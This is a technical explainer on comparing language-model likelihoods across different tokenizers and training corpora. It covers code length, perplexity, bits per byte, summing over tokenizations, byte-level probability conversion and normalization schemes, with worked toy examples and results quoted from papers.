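# Comparing likelihoods across language models with different tokenizers and training corpora

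## What is a language model's likelihood, and what does a difference between two models mean?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to any text. The models behind today's chatbots compute a probability for each possible next piece of text given the text so far, and these probabilities determine the probability of the whole text. A model's likelihood for a text is the probability it assigns to that text. Developers train a model by raising its likelihood for large collections of writing. Researchers then use likelihoods to decide which of two models predicts better, to combine several models into one predictor, or to flag text that looks unusual. Much of this work compares likelihoods from different models, but those models often split text differently and learn from different material, so their likelihoods may measure different things.

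### Tokens and vocabularies

The pieces are tokens, usually words or parts of words. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Most tokenizers are now built with byte-pair encoding, a data compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. It starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, replaces the most frequent pair with a new symbol wherever it occurs, then repeats. In English, "t" and "h" might merge early, then "th" and "e". Common words end up as single tokens and rare words stay in pieces. The vocabulary size equals the number of starting symbols plus merges.

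Many current versions of byte-pair encoding start from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit of storage that holds one plain English letter, so that every string has an encoding. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) calls byte-pair encoding the de facto standard. Vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 to 128,000 for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3 (Schaeffer and Koyejo, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, 2026). Because the merges come from counts in a particular corpus, running the same algorithm on different corpora produces different vocabularies, even when they are the same size.

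### From next-token probabilities to a code length

The chain rule of probability joins the steps together. If a tokenizer cuts a text x into tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, then

p(x) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ given t₁) × … × p(tₙ given all the tokens before it).

Several token sequences can usually spell the same string; the examples here use the one that the tokenizer actually produces. The probability of a page of ordinary prose can easily have hundreds of zeros after the decimal point, so everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum called the log-likelihood. Natural logarithms give it in nats and base-2 logarithms in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

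Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate a language model's average negative log-likelihood. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the fourth. The calculation takes the negative logarithm of the corresponding probability for every token to be predicted, then averages these values. Their sum, before averaging, is the negative log-likelihood of the whole text.

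That sum also tells us roughly how small a file the text can be compressed into using the model. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, at each token, narrows it to a share equal to that token's probability. As *Ranking LLMs by compression* (2024) describes, the final interval's length equals the probability of the text, and identifying that interval takes about −log₂ p(x) bits. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) puts the overhead at no more than 2 bits for the entire text, however long. The negative log-likelihood is called a code length because a text can be compressed into a smaller file using a model that gives it a higher probability.

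Decoding the compressed file requires the same model, so a strict count would add the bits needed to store the model's parameters, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. Likelihood comparisons normally leave those bits out, so they measure how well a trained model predicts, regardless of its size.

Suppose model A's tokenizer splits the 12-byte word "tokenization" into "token" and "ization", and the model gives each token a probability of 1/16. Model B's tokenizer splits it into "to", "ken", "iz" and "ation", and the model gives each token a probability of 1/4. The word's probability is 1/16 × 1/16 = 1/256 under model A and 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/256 under model B. An arithmetic coder would narrow its interval in two large steps with model A and four smaller ones with model B, but the final intervals would have the same length.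 Both code lengths are 8 bits, so the two models predict this word equally well.

### Loss and perplexity

Total negative log-likelihood grows with the length of the text, so most people instead report a loss, the average negative log-likelihood per unit of text, usually per token. Model A's total is 8 bits over two tokens, so its loss is 4 bits per token. Model B's total is also 8 bits, but over four tokens, so its loss is 2 bits per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which is 2 to the power of the loss in bits or, equivalently, *e* to the power of the loss in nats. Model A's perplexity is 16 and model B's is 4.

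The thesis *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages* (2015) gives the usual intuition that a perplexity of k is the uncertainty of throwing a fair k-sided die. Guessing "tokenization" is then like two throws of a sixteen-sided die for model A and four throws of a four-sided die for model B. The probability is 1 in 256 for both models, but their perplexities are 16 and 4 because perplexity is averaged per throw.

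Perplexity can make a tie look like a win for B, and it can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A trains for longer, until it gives each of its two tokens a probability of 1/8.

| Model | Token probabilities | Code length (bits) | Loss (bits per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/16, 1/16 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| A after more training | 1/8, 1/8 | 6 | 3 | 8 |

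The improved model A gives the word a probability of 1/64, four times what model B gives it. Model A's perplexity is still twice model B's.

Perplexity per token also depends on vocabulary size when a model has learned nothing. Schaeffer and Koyejo consider a model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens. Its loss per token is log V on any text, so its perplexity is V. That is about 50,000 with GPT-2's vocabulary and about 262,000 with Gemma 3's. Some of this effect remains in trained models. In *Paloma*, a benchmark of how well models fit text from many sources, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) warn that larger vocabularies tend to produce higher perplexities, and they advise using one fixed vocabulary for all models wherever an experiment allows it. The alternative is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which gives both models A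 and B a loss of 8/12, or about 0.67, bits per byte.

### What a difference in loss measures

A model's loss on a large test set estimates its average code length for text from some source. The source is whatever process produces the text, such as people writing web pages or programmers writing code. We write p for the source's distribution and q for the model's.

Even a perfect model has a loss above zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The lowest average code length that any model can reach is the source's entropy, H(p). A real model needs more bits than that, and the expected excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), which is the average over texts from the source of log p(x) − log q(x). *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) puts the relation in everyday terms: the bits used, minus the bits wasted, are the optimal number of bits. As a formula,

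expected loss of q = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The proof takes one line. Write −log q(x) as −log p(x) plus log p(x) − log q(x), then average both parts over the source. For two models a and b, subtract one equation from the other:

expected loss of a − expected loss of b = KL(p‖a) − KL(p‖b).

Nobody knows the entropy of written English, let alone of a mixed web corpus, so we cannot tell from a single loss how much comes from the model's errors and how much from the unpredictability of the text. Subtracting one model's loss from another's cancels the entropy, so the difference measures how much further one model is from the source than the other.

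Suppose a source produces "yes" with probability 3/4 and "no" with probability 1/4, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. Model a assigns each answer a probability of 1/2. Its expected loss is 1 bit, which is 0.19 bits above the entropy. Model b assigns 1/4 to "yes" and 3/4 to "no". Its expected loss is 1.60 bits, which is 0.79 bits above the entropy. The difference between the two losses is 0.60 bits, the same as the difference between the two excesses, because the entropy is common to both losses and cancels.

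The identity concerns averages, so the model that is better overall will sometimes assign a lower probability to a single text. A difference of d bits on one text means that one model assigns it 2 to the power d times the probability that the other does. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that the divergence is never negative, while the term for an individual string can be. Test sets have to be large because the result on a single text can differ from the average.

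A difference in loss also doesn't measure the distance between two models. Suppose a source produces "yes" and "no" equally often, one model gives "yes" a probability of 3/4, and another gives it 1/4. Their expected losses are equal, but they assign different probabilities to each answer, and the KL divergence between them is 0.79 bits.

Real models are often far apart in this sense, and even two with neighbouring places in a ranking can give very different probabilities to the same page. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates divergences between pairs of models from their log-likelihoods on 10,000 texts. Models of the same size whose training differed only in the random seed, which one would expect to have almost the same loss, were about 0.1 bits per byte apart. The median was 0.40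 between a model and the same model after further training (fine-tuning), 0.95 between random pairs of the same type, and 2.2 across types. For comparison, the same group estimated the entropy of the texts at about 0.71 bits per byte. Even a divergence of 0.40 bits per byte adds up to nearly 390 bits over a text of average length, 972 bytes.

### What the comparison needs

The entropy cancels only if it is the same for both models, which first requires scoring them on the same text. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) argue that likelihood measures information in the form of a text, and that two wordings of one meaning are different forms. They therefore object when researchers comparing languages score a sentence against its translation because the two have the same content. The objection applies equally to two paraphrases in English.

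Both models also need the same preceding context, because the next word is generally harder to predict with less context. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) analyzes this effect for a model that sees only the last l tokens. The lowest loss such a model can achieve is the entropy of the next token given those l tokens, which generally falls as l grows. If one model gets a longer window than the other, part of the difference between their losses is a difference in the lowest loss each can achieve. That may be fair if the longer window is one of the merits under test, but otherwise it is a flaw in the set-up.

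In practice, comparisons are often less strict than the theory. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) calls GPT-2's and GPT-3's perplexities on the text collection of that name directly comparable because the two models share a tokenizer and vocabulary. Both perplexities are therefore measured over the same tokens, but the paper scored GPT-2 in segments of up to 1,024 tokens and GPT-3 in segments of up to 2,048. GPT-3 had more context for many tokens, which will account for some of its advantage. When tokenizers differ, the model with longer tokens gets more text as context even if both windows hold the same number of tokens.

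The models must also assign probabilities to the same set of possible outcomes. Older models often replaced every rare word with one "unknown" symbol, and predicting that some rare word comes next is much easier than predicting which one. For this reason, the 2015 thesis restricted perplexity comparisons to models with the same vocabulary. Current models that can spell any string use different tokens but can produce the same strings, so the likelihoods they assign to a whole text can be compared even when their per-token values cannot.

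Finally, losses can be reported in nats or bits, and published figures do not always make clear which. A loss of 2 nats per token equals about 2.9 bits per token.

### Ranking, combining and setting a threshold

The theory above best fits a base model, which has only been pretrained to predict the next token in a large corpus. Post-training then uses examples, preferences or rewards to shape how the model behaves, and so changes its probabilities for purposes other than predicting the corpus.

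People use likelihoods in three ways, and the conditions matter to a different degree for each. Ranking requires the least, because only the sign of the difference matters. The open model-building project Marin documents a method for this called *perplexity gap analysis*. Two models score the same documents, each with its own tokenizer, and the software spreads the token losses over each document's bytes. A positive gap means that the first model predicted that kind of text worse. This comparison doesn't require knowing the entropy of the documents.

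Combining two models requires more than their total probabilities for a text. One simple method is to average their next-token probabilities, but this requires both models to have the same list of candidates at the same point in the text. Models A and B give "tokenization" the same total probability, but after "token", model A's candidates include "ization", while model B's next piece is "iz". Their probabilities can't be averaged until both sets are converted to common outcomes. The size of the probabilities also matters, because a model that is far too confident will dominate the average, even if its overconfidence wouldn't have changed its rank.

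Comparing a likelihood with a fixed threshold does not cancel the entropy of the text. The same model may exceed a perplexity limit on a dense legal contract and stay under it on a nursery rhyme, without any fault in its predictions. Monitors can avoid some of this problem by comparing several models on the same input. *Ask a Local* (2025) detects hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, by flagging passages where the perplexities of several specialized models diverge. Because the models have different tokenizers, the method first takes the highest token perplexity in each word, since an average would favour models that split words into more tokens. This only partly corrects for the different tokenizers. For the word "tokenization", the highest value is 16 for model A and 4 for model B, a fourfold difference, even though both models give the word the same probability.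 Adding up the code lengths of the tokens would give 8 bits for each model.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in November for using perplexity to compare models between developers and to inform shared safety standards. For the comparison, the laboratories would need a common test text, context and unit. A standard with a numerical limit would also require the same perplexity to imply about the same degree of capability in every laboratory's model.

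## Why is the probability of a token sequence not the probability of the text?

The examples so far scored each text on its canonical tokenization, the one token sequence that the tokenizer produces for it. But a vocabulary that contains "token" usually contains "to" and "ken" as well, so a model can spell the same word in several ways, and it gives each of them some probability. The string probability of a text is the total:

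p(text) = the sum of p(t) over every token sequence t that spells the text.

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, "a", "b" and "ab", and the tokenizer turns the text "ab" into the single token "ab". A model starts a text with "ab" with probability 0.50, with "a" 0.30 and with "b" 0.20. After "a" it gives "b" a probability of 0.10 and otherwise ends the text. After "ab" or "b" the text ends for certain. Two token sequences then spell "ab":

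| Token sequence | Probability |
|---|---|
| ab | 0.50 |
| a, b | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| Total | 0.53 |

The canonical tokenization alone gives a code length of 1.00 bit, while summing over all tokenizations gives 0.92 bits. Because no term in the sum can be negative, the canonical probability is a lower bound on the string's probability, and the canonical code length is an upper bound on the string's code length. Standard evaluations report this upper bound, including those that use bits per byte as Schaeffer and Koyejo define it, which is computed from the total loss over the tokenizer's own sequence.

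### Why models give probability to sequences they never saw

With an ordinary tokenizer, the training data contain only canonical tokenizations, so an ideal model would give all other token sequences a probability of zero. Real models can't do this, because their last step (the softmax) gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability at every position. Training makes the probabilities of non-canonical sequences small but never zero.

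As a result, the canonical probabilities of all possible texts add up to less than 1. In the toy model they are 0.50 for "ab", 0.27 for "a" and 0.20 for "b", for a total of 0.97. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing every canonical probability by this total, which would raise the probability of "ab" to about 0.515. In tests on three GPT-2 models and three Llama 3 models, using news text and Wikipedia articles, this shortened the code length by 0.8 to 2.0 bits per text, or roughly 0.3% to 1%.

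The saving also shows how often a model writes canonically, because it equals −log₂ of the share of the model's own output that is canonical from start to finish. For Llama 3.1 8B the saving was 1.4 bits, which implies a share of about 38%. A single non-canonical split makes a whole sample non-canonical, however long it is, so a low share doesn't mean that such splits are common. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also found that the canonical share falls as samples get longer. Most of the non-canonical samples it examined were not English prose, and many were code or used unusual characters.

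Summing gives the probability that the unmodified model generates the text, while rescaling gives the text's probability under a corrected model that never generates a non-canonical token sequence.

### Estimating the sum

There are 78 ways to tokenize "Hello, world" with GPT-2's vocabulary. The number grows exponentially with the length of the text, and Geh and colleagues count more than 10^267 ways to tokenize the abstract of their paper with Llama 2's vocabulary.

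If the probability of each token depended only on the token before it, a program could add up even a large number of sequences quickly by reusing partial sums. In a large language model, the probability depends on every earlier token, so two sequences that reach the same letter by different splits need separate calculations. Geh and colleagues proved that computing the sum exactly is, in general, at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody knows a fast method. Even finding the single most probable tokenization is NP-hard.

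Researchers therefore estimate the sum, usually by importance sampling. They draw token sequences at random from a simpler distribution, divide the model's probability for each sequence by the chance of drawing it, and average the results. In the toy case, suppose a fair coin chooses between the two spellings of "ab". Drawing "ab" gives 0.50/0.5 = 1.00, and drawing "a, b" gives 0.03/0.5 = 0.06. The average over many draws approaches 0.53, but the average of a few draws could be far off. A single draw would give exactly 0.53 if the coin were weighted in proportion to the model's probabilities for the two spellings, but computing those weights requires the sum itself.

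Much of the work has gone into finding a good distribution to draw splits from. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, used a tokenizer that assigns probabilities to different splits, a kind of tokenizer most current models don't have. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, introduced a method that doesn't need one. It cuts the text into blocks of about a word, uses the language model to score up to 128 splits of each block, and draws one split before moving to the next block.

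Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) describe a method that needs less computation in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*. Scoring a finished sequence takes one pass through the model, whereas generating it takes one pass per token. They therefore list distinct sequences without running the model, then score them all and add up the scores. They start with sequences that differ from the canonical one only in having one token split in two, because they found much of the non-canonical probability there, and then add random short sequences. Because the sequences are distinct, their total can't exceed the full sum, so it is a lower bound.

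They used this to check importance sampling. They compared the two methods on the non-canonical part of the sum, using the same number of sequences for each and a sampler like the one Geh and colleagues had used. The sampler's estimate fell below the guaranteed minimum in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset, so some earlier estimates of the gap are probably too small.

### How large the gap is

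Cao and Rimell trained English and German models on news and estimated the sum from 128 tokenizations of each document. On held-out English news, perplexity per word barely changed, from 22.62 to 22.56. On scientific abstracts, which were very different from the training data, it fell by 1.9%, from 179.2 to about 175.9. Because perplexity is exponential in code length, this is a saving of only about 0.03 bits out of 7.5 bits per word, or 0.4%.

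Chirkova and colleagues measured code length directly, on GPT-2 and on BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. A selection of their results shows how much the gap varies:

| Text | Model | Canonical (bits per character) | Summed (bits per character) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | GPT-2 | 0.942 | 0.939 | 0.3% |
| Transcribed speeches | GPT-2 | 1.023 | 1.003 | 2.0% |
| Transcribed speeches | BLOOM | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0.2% |
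| Tweets | GPT-2 | 1.961 | 1.930 | 1.6% |
| Tweets | BLOOM | 1.789 | 1.765 | 1.3% |
| French | BLOOM | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.1% |
| Basque | BLOOM | 1.243 | 1.227 | 1.3% |
| C++ code | BLOOM | 0.605 | 0.599 | 1.0% |

The gap is at most 0.5% in only about half of the paper's sixteen comparisons, though according to the abstract this holds in most cases. The two rows for speeches matter most for comparing models, because the gap on the same text is about ten times as large for GPT-2 as for BLOOM. Subtracting one model's score from the other's therefore doesn't cancel the error.

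Rare words account for much of the gap. In Wikipedia text, the sampling method chose the canonical split with a probability above 0.999 for 90% of blocks, such as "larger" and "resemble". The probability was below one half for 0.7% of blocks, including "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic". Geh and colleagues found an extreme case in "Hypnopaturist". Under one model, the canonical split, "Hyp, nop, atu, rist", has 0.0004 of the string's probability, while "Hyp, no, patu, rist" has 0.9948. Scoring only the canonical split would overstate the word's code length by about 11 bits. On ordinary sentences from a question-answering benchmark, however, their estimates of the total probability across all splits were never meaningfully above the probability of the canonical split.

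In longer texts, repeated words limit the gap between the probability of a single token sequence and the probability of the text. For words that occur more than once in a held-out news document, Cao and Rimell found an average loss per word of 4.2 at the first occurrence, 2.6 at a later occurrence with the same tokens, and 16.7 at a later occurrence with different tokens. Once a word has been split one way, the model gives a high probability to the same split again, so sequences that keep changing the split have almost no probability.

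In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) approximated the sum for four newer models on Wikipedia text and found code lengths 16% to 19% below the canonical ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, code length fell from 0.66 to 0.53 bits per byte. They attribute the gap partly to passages where the most probable tokenization is not the canonical one. But they used only the first 4,000 bytes of one test set, and the gap is at least eight times the largest that Chirkova and colleagues measured. The result would need replication on more text before being treated as typical.

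Adding the other tokenizations of a text might also change which of several answers a model ranks first, but the evidence is mixed. Geh and colleagues raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points, averaged over three benchmarks, by summing over sampled tokenizations. The gain came from stopping at a tuned number of samples, before the estimate had settled, so it doesn't show that the true string probability is a better score. Pohl and colleagues ranked answers by the probability of their non-canonical tokenizations alone and usually did worse. For example, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy fell from 93% to 81% on a set of science questions.

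*Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that models still perform well on tasks when their input arrives in non-canonical tokens, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) adds that this depends on the language. These findings concern how well models process unusual splits, not how likely models are to generate them. A model may correctly process a word split into single letters and still give that split almost no probability.

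### Prompts that end inside a token

The gap between the two probabilities is usually small for whole texts, but it can be very large when a text stops in the middle of a token and the model is used to predict what comes next.

Vieira and colleagues give GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model gives " one" a probability of 0.98 and goes on to complete the proverb. When they add a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" drops to 0.0000005 and the model writes something else. GPT-2's vocabulary has a token for " one" with the space attached, so in the training data a separate space token almost never comes just before "one". The extra space therefore lowers the probability of words that normally carry their own space, even when one of them is the right continuation.

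Phan, Amos and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, call this mismatch tokenization bias. It occurs whenever the probability of the next byte given the bytes so far differs from its probability given the canonical tokens of those bytes. (The second probability is the total for all tokens that start with that byte.)

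Their simplest example is a source that writes only "A" and "B", where another "A" follows an "A" 60% of the time. The vocabulary is "A", "B" and "AA". The tokenizer merges any two neighbouring "A" tokens, so in the training data a single token "A" never comes before another "A". A perfectly trained model given the prompt "A" will therefore predict "B" with certainty. The model has learned the token sequences correctly, but the single token "A" also implies that no second "A" followed, which the person who typed the letter didn't mean to say.

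### Converting tokens into bytes

The conversion by Phan and colleagues removes the bias without any further training. It keeps track of every token sequence that the text might turn out to have, including those whose last token runs past the end of the prompt. The toy model from the start of this section shows the steps, with the prompt "a":

1. Find the token sequences that cover the prompt. Here they are "a" and "ab".
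2. Add their probabilities. The result, 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80, is the probability that a text begins with the letter "a". Each text has only one canonical tokenization, so the sum counts no text twice.
3. For each possible next byte, add up the sequences that lead to it. Some are already on the list, because their last token runs past the prompt and contains that byte next. The others consist of the prompt's canonical tokens followed by a new token that starts with that byte. For "b", these are "ab" with 0.50 and "a, b" with 0.03, which makes 0.53.
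4. Divide by the total from step 2. The probability that "b" comes next is 0.53/0.80, or about 66%. Feeding the model the token "a" would have given 10%.
5. Choose a byte, keep the sequences that agree with it, and return to step 3.

Searching a long prompt from left to right for its covering sequences would be slow, so the search runs backwards. For each possible ending of the prompt, it looks up all tokens that start with that ending, tokenizes the rest of the prompt normally, and keeps the combination only if the tokenizer could have produced it. With the paper's small example vocabulary, the prompt "yummy" has three covering sequences: "yum, my", "yum, myu" and "yum, m, yum". The search happens only once, and each new byte after that needs about one run of the model.

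The method called "exact" in the paper's title is exact only if the model gives non-canonical sequences zero probability. If the toy model never produced "b" after the token "a", the answer in step 4 would be 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%. A trained model still gives non-canonical sequences small probabilities, and the method is exact only when these are removed.

The bias lowers accuracy when a model fills in missing code, because a programmer's cursor is often in the middle of a token. On a Python test with such prompts, the conversion raised CodeLlama-7B's success rate from 45.0% to 63.9%. A simpler fix called token healing reached 62.7%. It deletes the last token of the prompt and requires the next token to start with the deleted text. Token healing takes little compute and is usually sufficient, but it goes back only one token. For example, GPT-2 splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", " wor"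 and "l". After token healing deletes the "l", the model generates "l" again and continues the text as "worlwide". The conversion avoids this problem because its covering sequences include "Hello, world".

Vieira and colleagues also use covering sequences, but they include the non-canonical ones. "Hello, worl" has 36,608 such covers, so the method uses beam search, which keeps only the most probable ones at each step. This loses little of the probability in this example, because a single cover holds 98% of it. With Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 8 groups of sequences gave nearly the same next-byte probabilities as keeping 128, and it processed about 27 bytes per second instead of 3.

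The choice between the two conversions matters when someone multiplies the next-byte probabilities to score a whole text. Under the assumption of Phan and colleagues, the product is the canonical probability, so their method corrects the problem at token boundaries but doesn't close the gap between the canonical probability and the string probability. The method of Vieira and colleagues approximates the string probability. Both conversions give models with different vocabularies a common set of outcomes, so people also use them to combine models.

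### Words that carry their space with them

The boundary problem also affects the probability of a single word, though less severely. GPT-style vocabularies attach the space to the start of the next word, so the token " dog" doesn't show whether the word has ended. It could continue as "dogs" or "dogma". Multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens therefore gives the probability that the text continues with those letters, which is higher than the probability of the word.

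Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive the correction:

p(word) = p(the word's tokens) × p(a new word starts after it) / p(a new word starts before it).

The numerator includes the probability that this word ends where it should, and the denominator divides out the probability that the previous word ended, which the model had counted as part of this word's leading space. Suppose " dog" has a probability of 0.020, the probability that a new word starts at that point is 0.96, and the probability that another new word starts after " dog" is 0.90. The corrected probability is 0.020 × 0.90/0.96, or about 0.019. Both extra terms come from next-token probabilities that the model has already computed.

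Oh and Schuler (2024) independently identified the same problem and proposed a similar solution. Many studies of human reading had used the uncorrected values. When Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier analyses with the correction, the measured quantities changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions stayed the same.

Some tokenizers mark the end of a word instead of the beginning, and their models need no correction. If the correction were left out, a word-by-word comparison of the two kinds of model would count the probability of the same word boundary toward different words. The problem nearly disappears over a whole text, because the numerator of each word's correction fraction is the denominator of the next word's. These cancel in the product, leaving only the first and last terms.

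### Where the text ends

A model marks the end of a text with a special token, and whether a score includes that token changes what the score means. The letter "a" in the toy model has three different probabilities:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The whole text is "a" | 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 |
| The first token is "a" | 0.30 |
| The text begins with the letter "a" | 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80 |

Scoring software that leaves out the end-of-text token computes the probability that the output begins with the given text, which usually isn't the intended quantity. For a long document that stops at a natural break, the difference is a few bits out of thousands. For a one-word answer, it can change which model scores higher. The score should include the end token if it is meant to measure whether the model would give exactly this answer, and both models should be scored the same way.

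Phan and colleagues note that some models, such as the Yi series, have no token that marks the start of a text, so they give no probability for the first token. To compare such a model with another, we have to score both only on the text that follows a shared piece of context.

### When the canonical score is good enough

Ranking two models on whole documents rarely requires estimating the sum over tokenizations for both. Suppose model A has the shorter canonical code length. Including the other tokenizations can only shorten the code lengths, so the order can reverse only if B's falls by more than A's lead. In the table above, BLOOM leads GPT-2 on speeches by 0.121 bits per character. The sum lowers GPT-2's figure by only 0.020, so BLOOM stays ahead however much the sum lowers its own figure. The measurements of Chirkova and colleagues suggest that a lead of more than about 2% would not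 reverse on ordinary text. If reductions as large as those reported by Vieira and colleagues proved common, even leads well over 10% could reverse.

The canonical score is less reliable for rare names, invented words and short strings, where one unusual split can make up much of the total probability. It is also unreliable for models whose developers deliberately varied the tokenization during training, since those models spread their probability over many splits. When the text is a model's own output, it is best to save the tokens as the model generates them, because retokenizing the finished text can produce a different sequence with a different probability.

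## Which unit should the loss be divided by?

Whether a code length comes from the canonical tokenization or from an estimate of the full sum, turning it into a loss means dividing it by the length of the text, which people can count in tokens, characters or bytes. For a text with a code length of L bits, N tokens, C characters and B bytes,

loss per token = L / N

bits per character = L / C

bits per byte = L / B.

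The loss per token in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. Anyone who knows how many tokens a tokenizer made of the text can therefore convert a published perplexity:

bits per byte = (N / B) × log₂(perplexity).

Replacing B with C in the same formula gives bits per character. *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity* (Bauwens, 2024) derives this step by step. A loss in nats must first be multiplied by 1.44 to convert it to bits.

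### How the unit can reverse a ranking

Take a new pair of models, A and B, and a text of 1,000 bytes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss (bits per token) | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Perplexity | 8 | 11.3 |
| Code length (bits) | 750 | 700 |
| Bits per byte | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Model A has the lower perplexity, but model B predicts the text better because its code is 50 bits shorter. Dividing by bytes keeps the models in the right order because both code lengths are divided by the same number, 1,000. Dividing by tokens gives each model a different divisor, and A's is larger because its tokenizer cuts the text into more pieces. Losses are comparable across tokenizers if the divisor doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits the text, a general rule that Schaeffer and Koyejo trace to a 2019 blog post by Sabrina Mielke.

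Ordinary byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols. *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (Nouri, 2026) describes a version that favours pairs occurring together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. On held-out Wikipedia text, this version lowered perplexity per token by 12% to 13% but bits per character by only about 1%.

The improvement is smaller than the drop in perplexity for two reasons. Perplexity is exponential in the loss, so the drop from 312.8 to 271.5 on the validation text corresponds to a drop in loss from 8.29 to 8.08 bits per token, or 2.5%. The new tokenizer also splits the same text into 1.5% more tokens, which cancels more than half of that reduction when the loss is summed over the whole text.

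Even the 1% improvement is uncertain, because each figure comes from one training run of a small model on a million characters. When Nouri repeated the comparison at five vocabulary sizes, the new tokenizer was better at four of them. But one tokenizer in these repeat runs scored 3.77 bits per character, while the one in the main experiment, with the same number of tokens per character, scored 3.58. That difference is more than five times the improvement.

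### Perplexity in another model's tokens

Taylor and McCoy propose keeping perplexity and expressing it in the tokens of a reference model. They call the result the Weighted Perplexity Benchmark. If a model's own tokenizer cuts the text into n tokens and the reference tokenizer cuts it into m, then

normalized perplexity = perplexity^(n / m).

Taking logarithms shows what this does. The logarithm of the normalized perplexity is the model's total code length divided by m. On a fixed text, m is the same for every model, just as the number of bytes is, so

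log₂(normalized perplexity) = bits per byte × bytes per reference token.

The last factor is a constant, so the benchmark only changes the units of bits per byte and always ranks models in the same order. With model A's tokenizer as the reference, model B's normalized perplexity is 2^(700/250), or about 7.0, compared with 8 for model A. These units may suit readers who are used to perplexities, but anyone adding a model needs the reference tokenizer's token count for exactly the same text.

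The conversion can change how models rank. Taylor and McCoy scored 18 models on a Wikipedia test set, with Llama 3's tokenizer as the reference. Mixtral's tokenizer produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama's, and the conversion raised the perplexity of Mixtral 8x7B from 4.10 to 4.99. Gemma 3 27B rose only from 4.74 to 4.90, so Mixtral fell behind it. Three other pairs of models also switched order, including Qwen 3 30B-A3B, which was ahead of Llama 3.1 8B before the conversion and behind it afterwards.

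Some of these results are too close to show which model is better. Five of the six token counts that Taylor and McCoy list are multiples of 512, which suggests that the software scored the text in chunks of 512 tokens and dropped the remainder. Mixtral's tokens are shorter, so each of its chunks held about 10% less text than Gemma's and gave it less context. Mixtral's code is only about 1% longer than Gemma's, and the smaller context could explain that difference.

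### Subtracting a simple model's loss

Another proposal compares each model with a very simple one that uses the same tokenizer. A unigram model ignores context and gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. Roh, Oh and Lee (2020), in *Unigram-Normalized Perplexity as a Language Model Performance Measure with Different Vocabulary Sizes*, divide out the unigram model's probabilities, so that the score measures how much the larger model improves on them. Tao and colleagues (2024) turned this into a loss and used it to predict the best vocabulary size for a model of a given size:

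unigram-normalized loss = model's loss per token − unigram model's loss per token.

Roh and colleagues describe the metric as robust to vocabulary size. Schaeffer and Koyejo object that the evidence covers only vocabularies of whole words: the proof divides a single word type in two, and the experiments drop rare words. Neither tests what happens when a tokenizer cuts the same word into a different number of pieces. For that case, Schaeffer and Koyejo rewrite the loss as

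unigram-normalized loss = bytes per token × (model's bits per byte − unigram model's bits per byte).

Subtracting a unigram model's loss per token leaves the same problem as loss per token, because the number of bytes per token still depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a unigram model needs 9.5 bits per token with A's tokenizer and 9.8 with B's. Model A then scores 3.0 − 9.5 = −6.5 and model B scores 3.5 − 9.8 = −6.3. Lower is better, so A again gets the better score, although B needs fewer bits for the text. B's longer tokens also improve its unigram model, which needs 1,960 bits for the text against 2,375 for A's, so B is compared with a stronger baseline.

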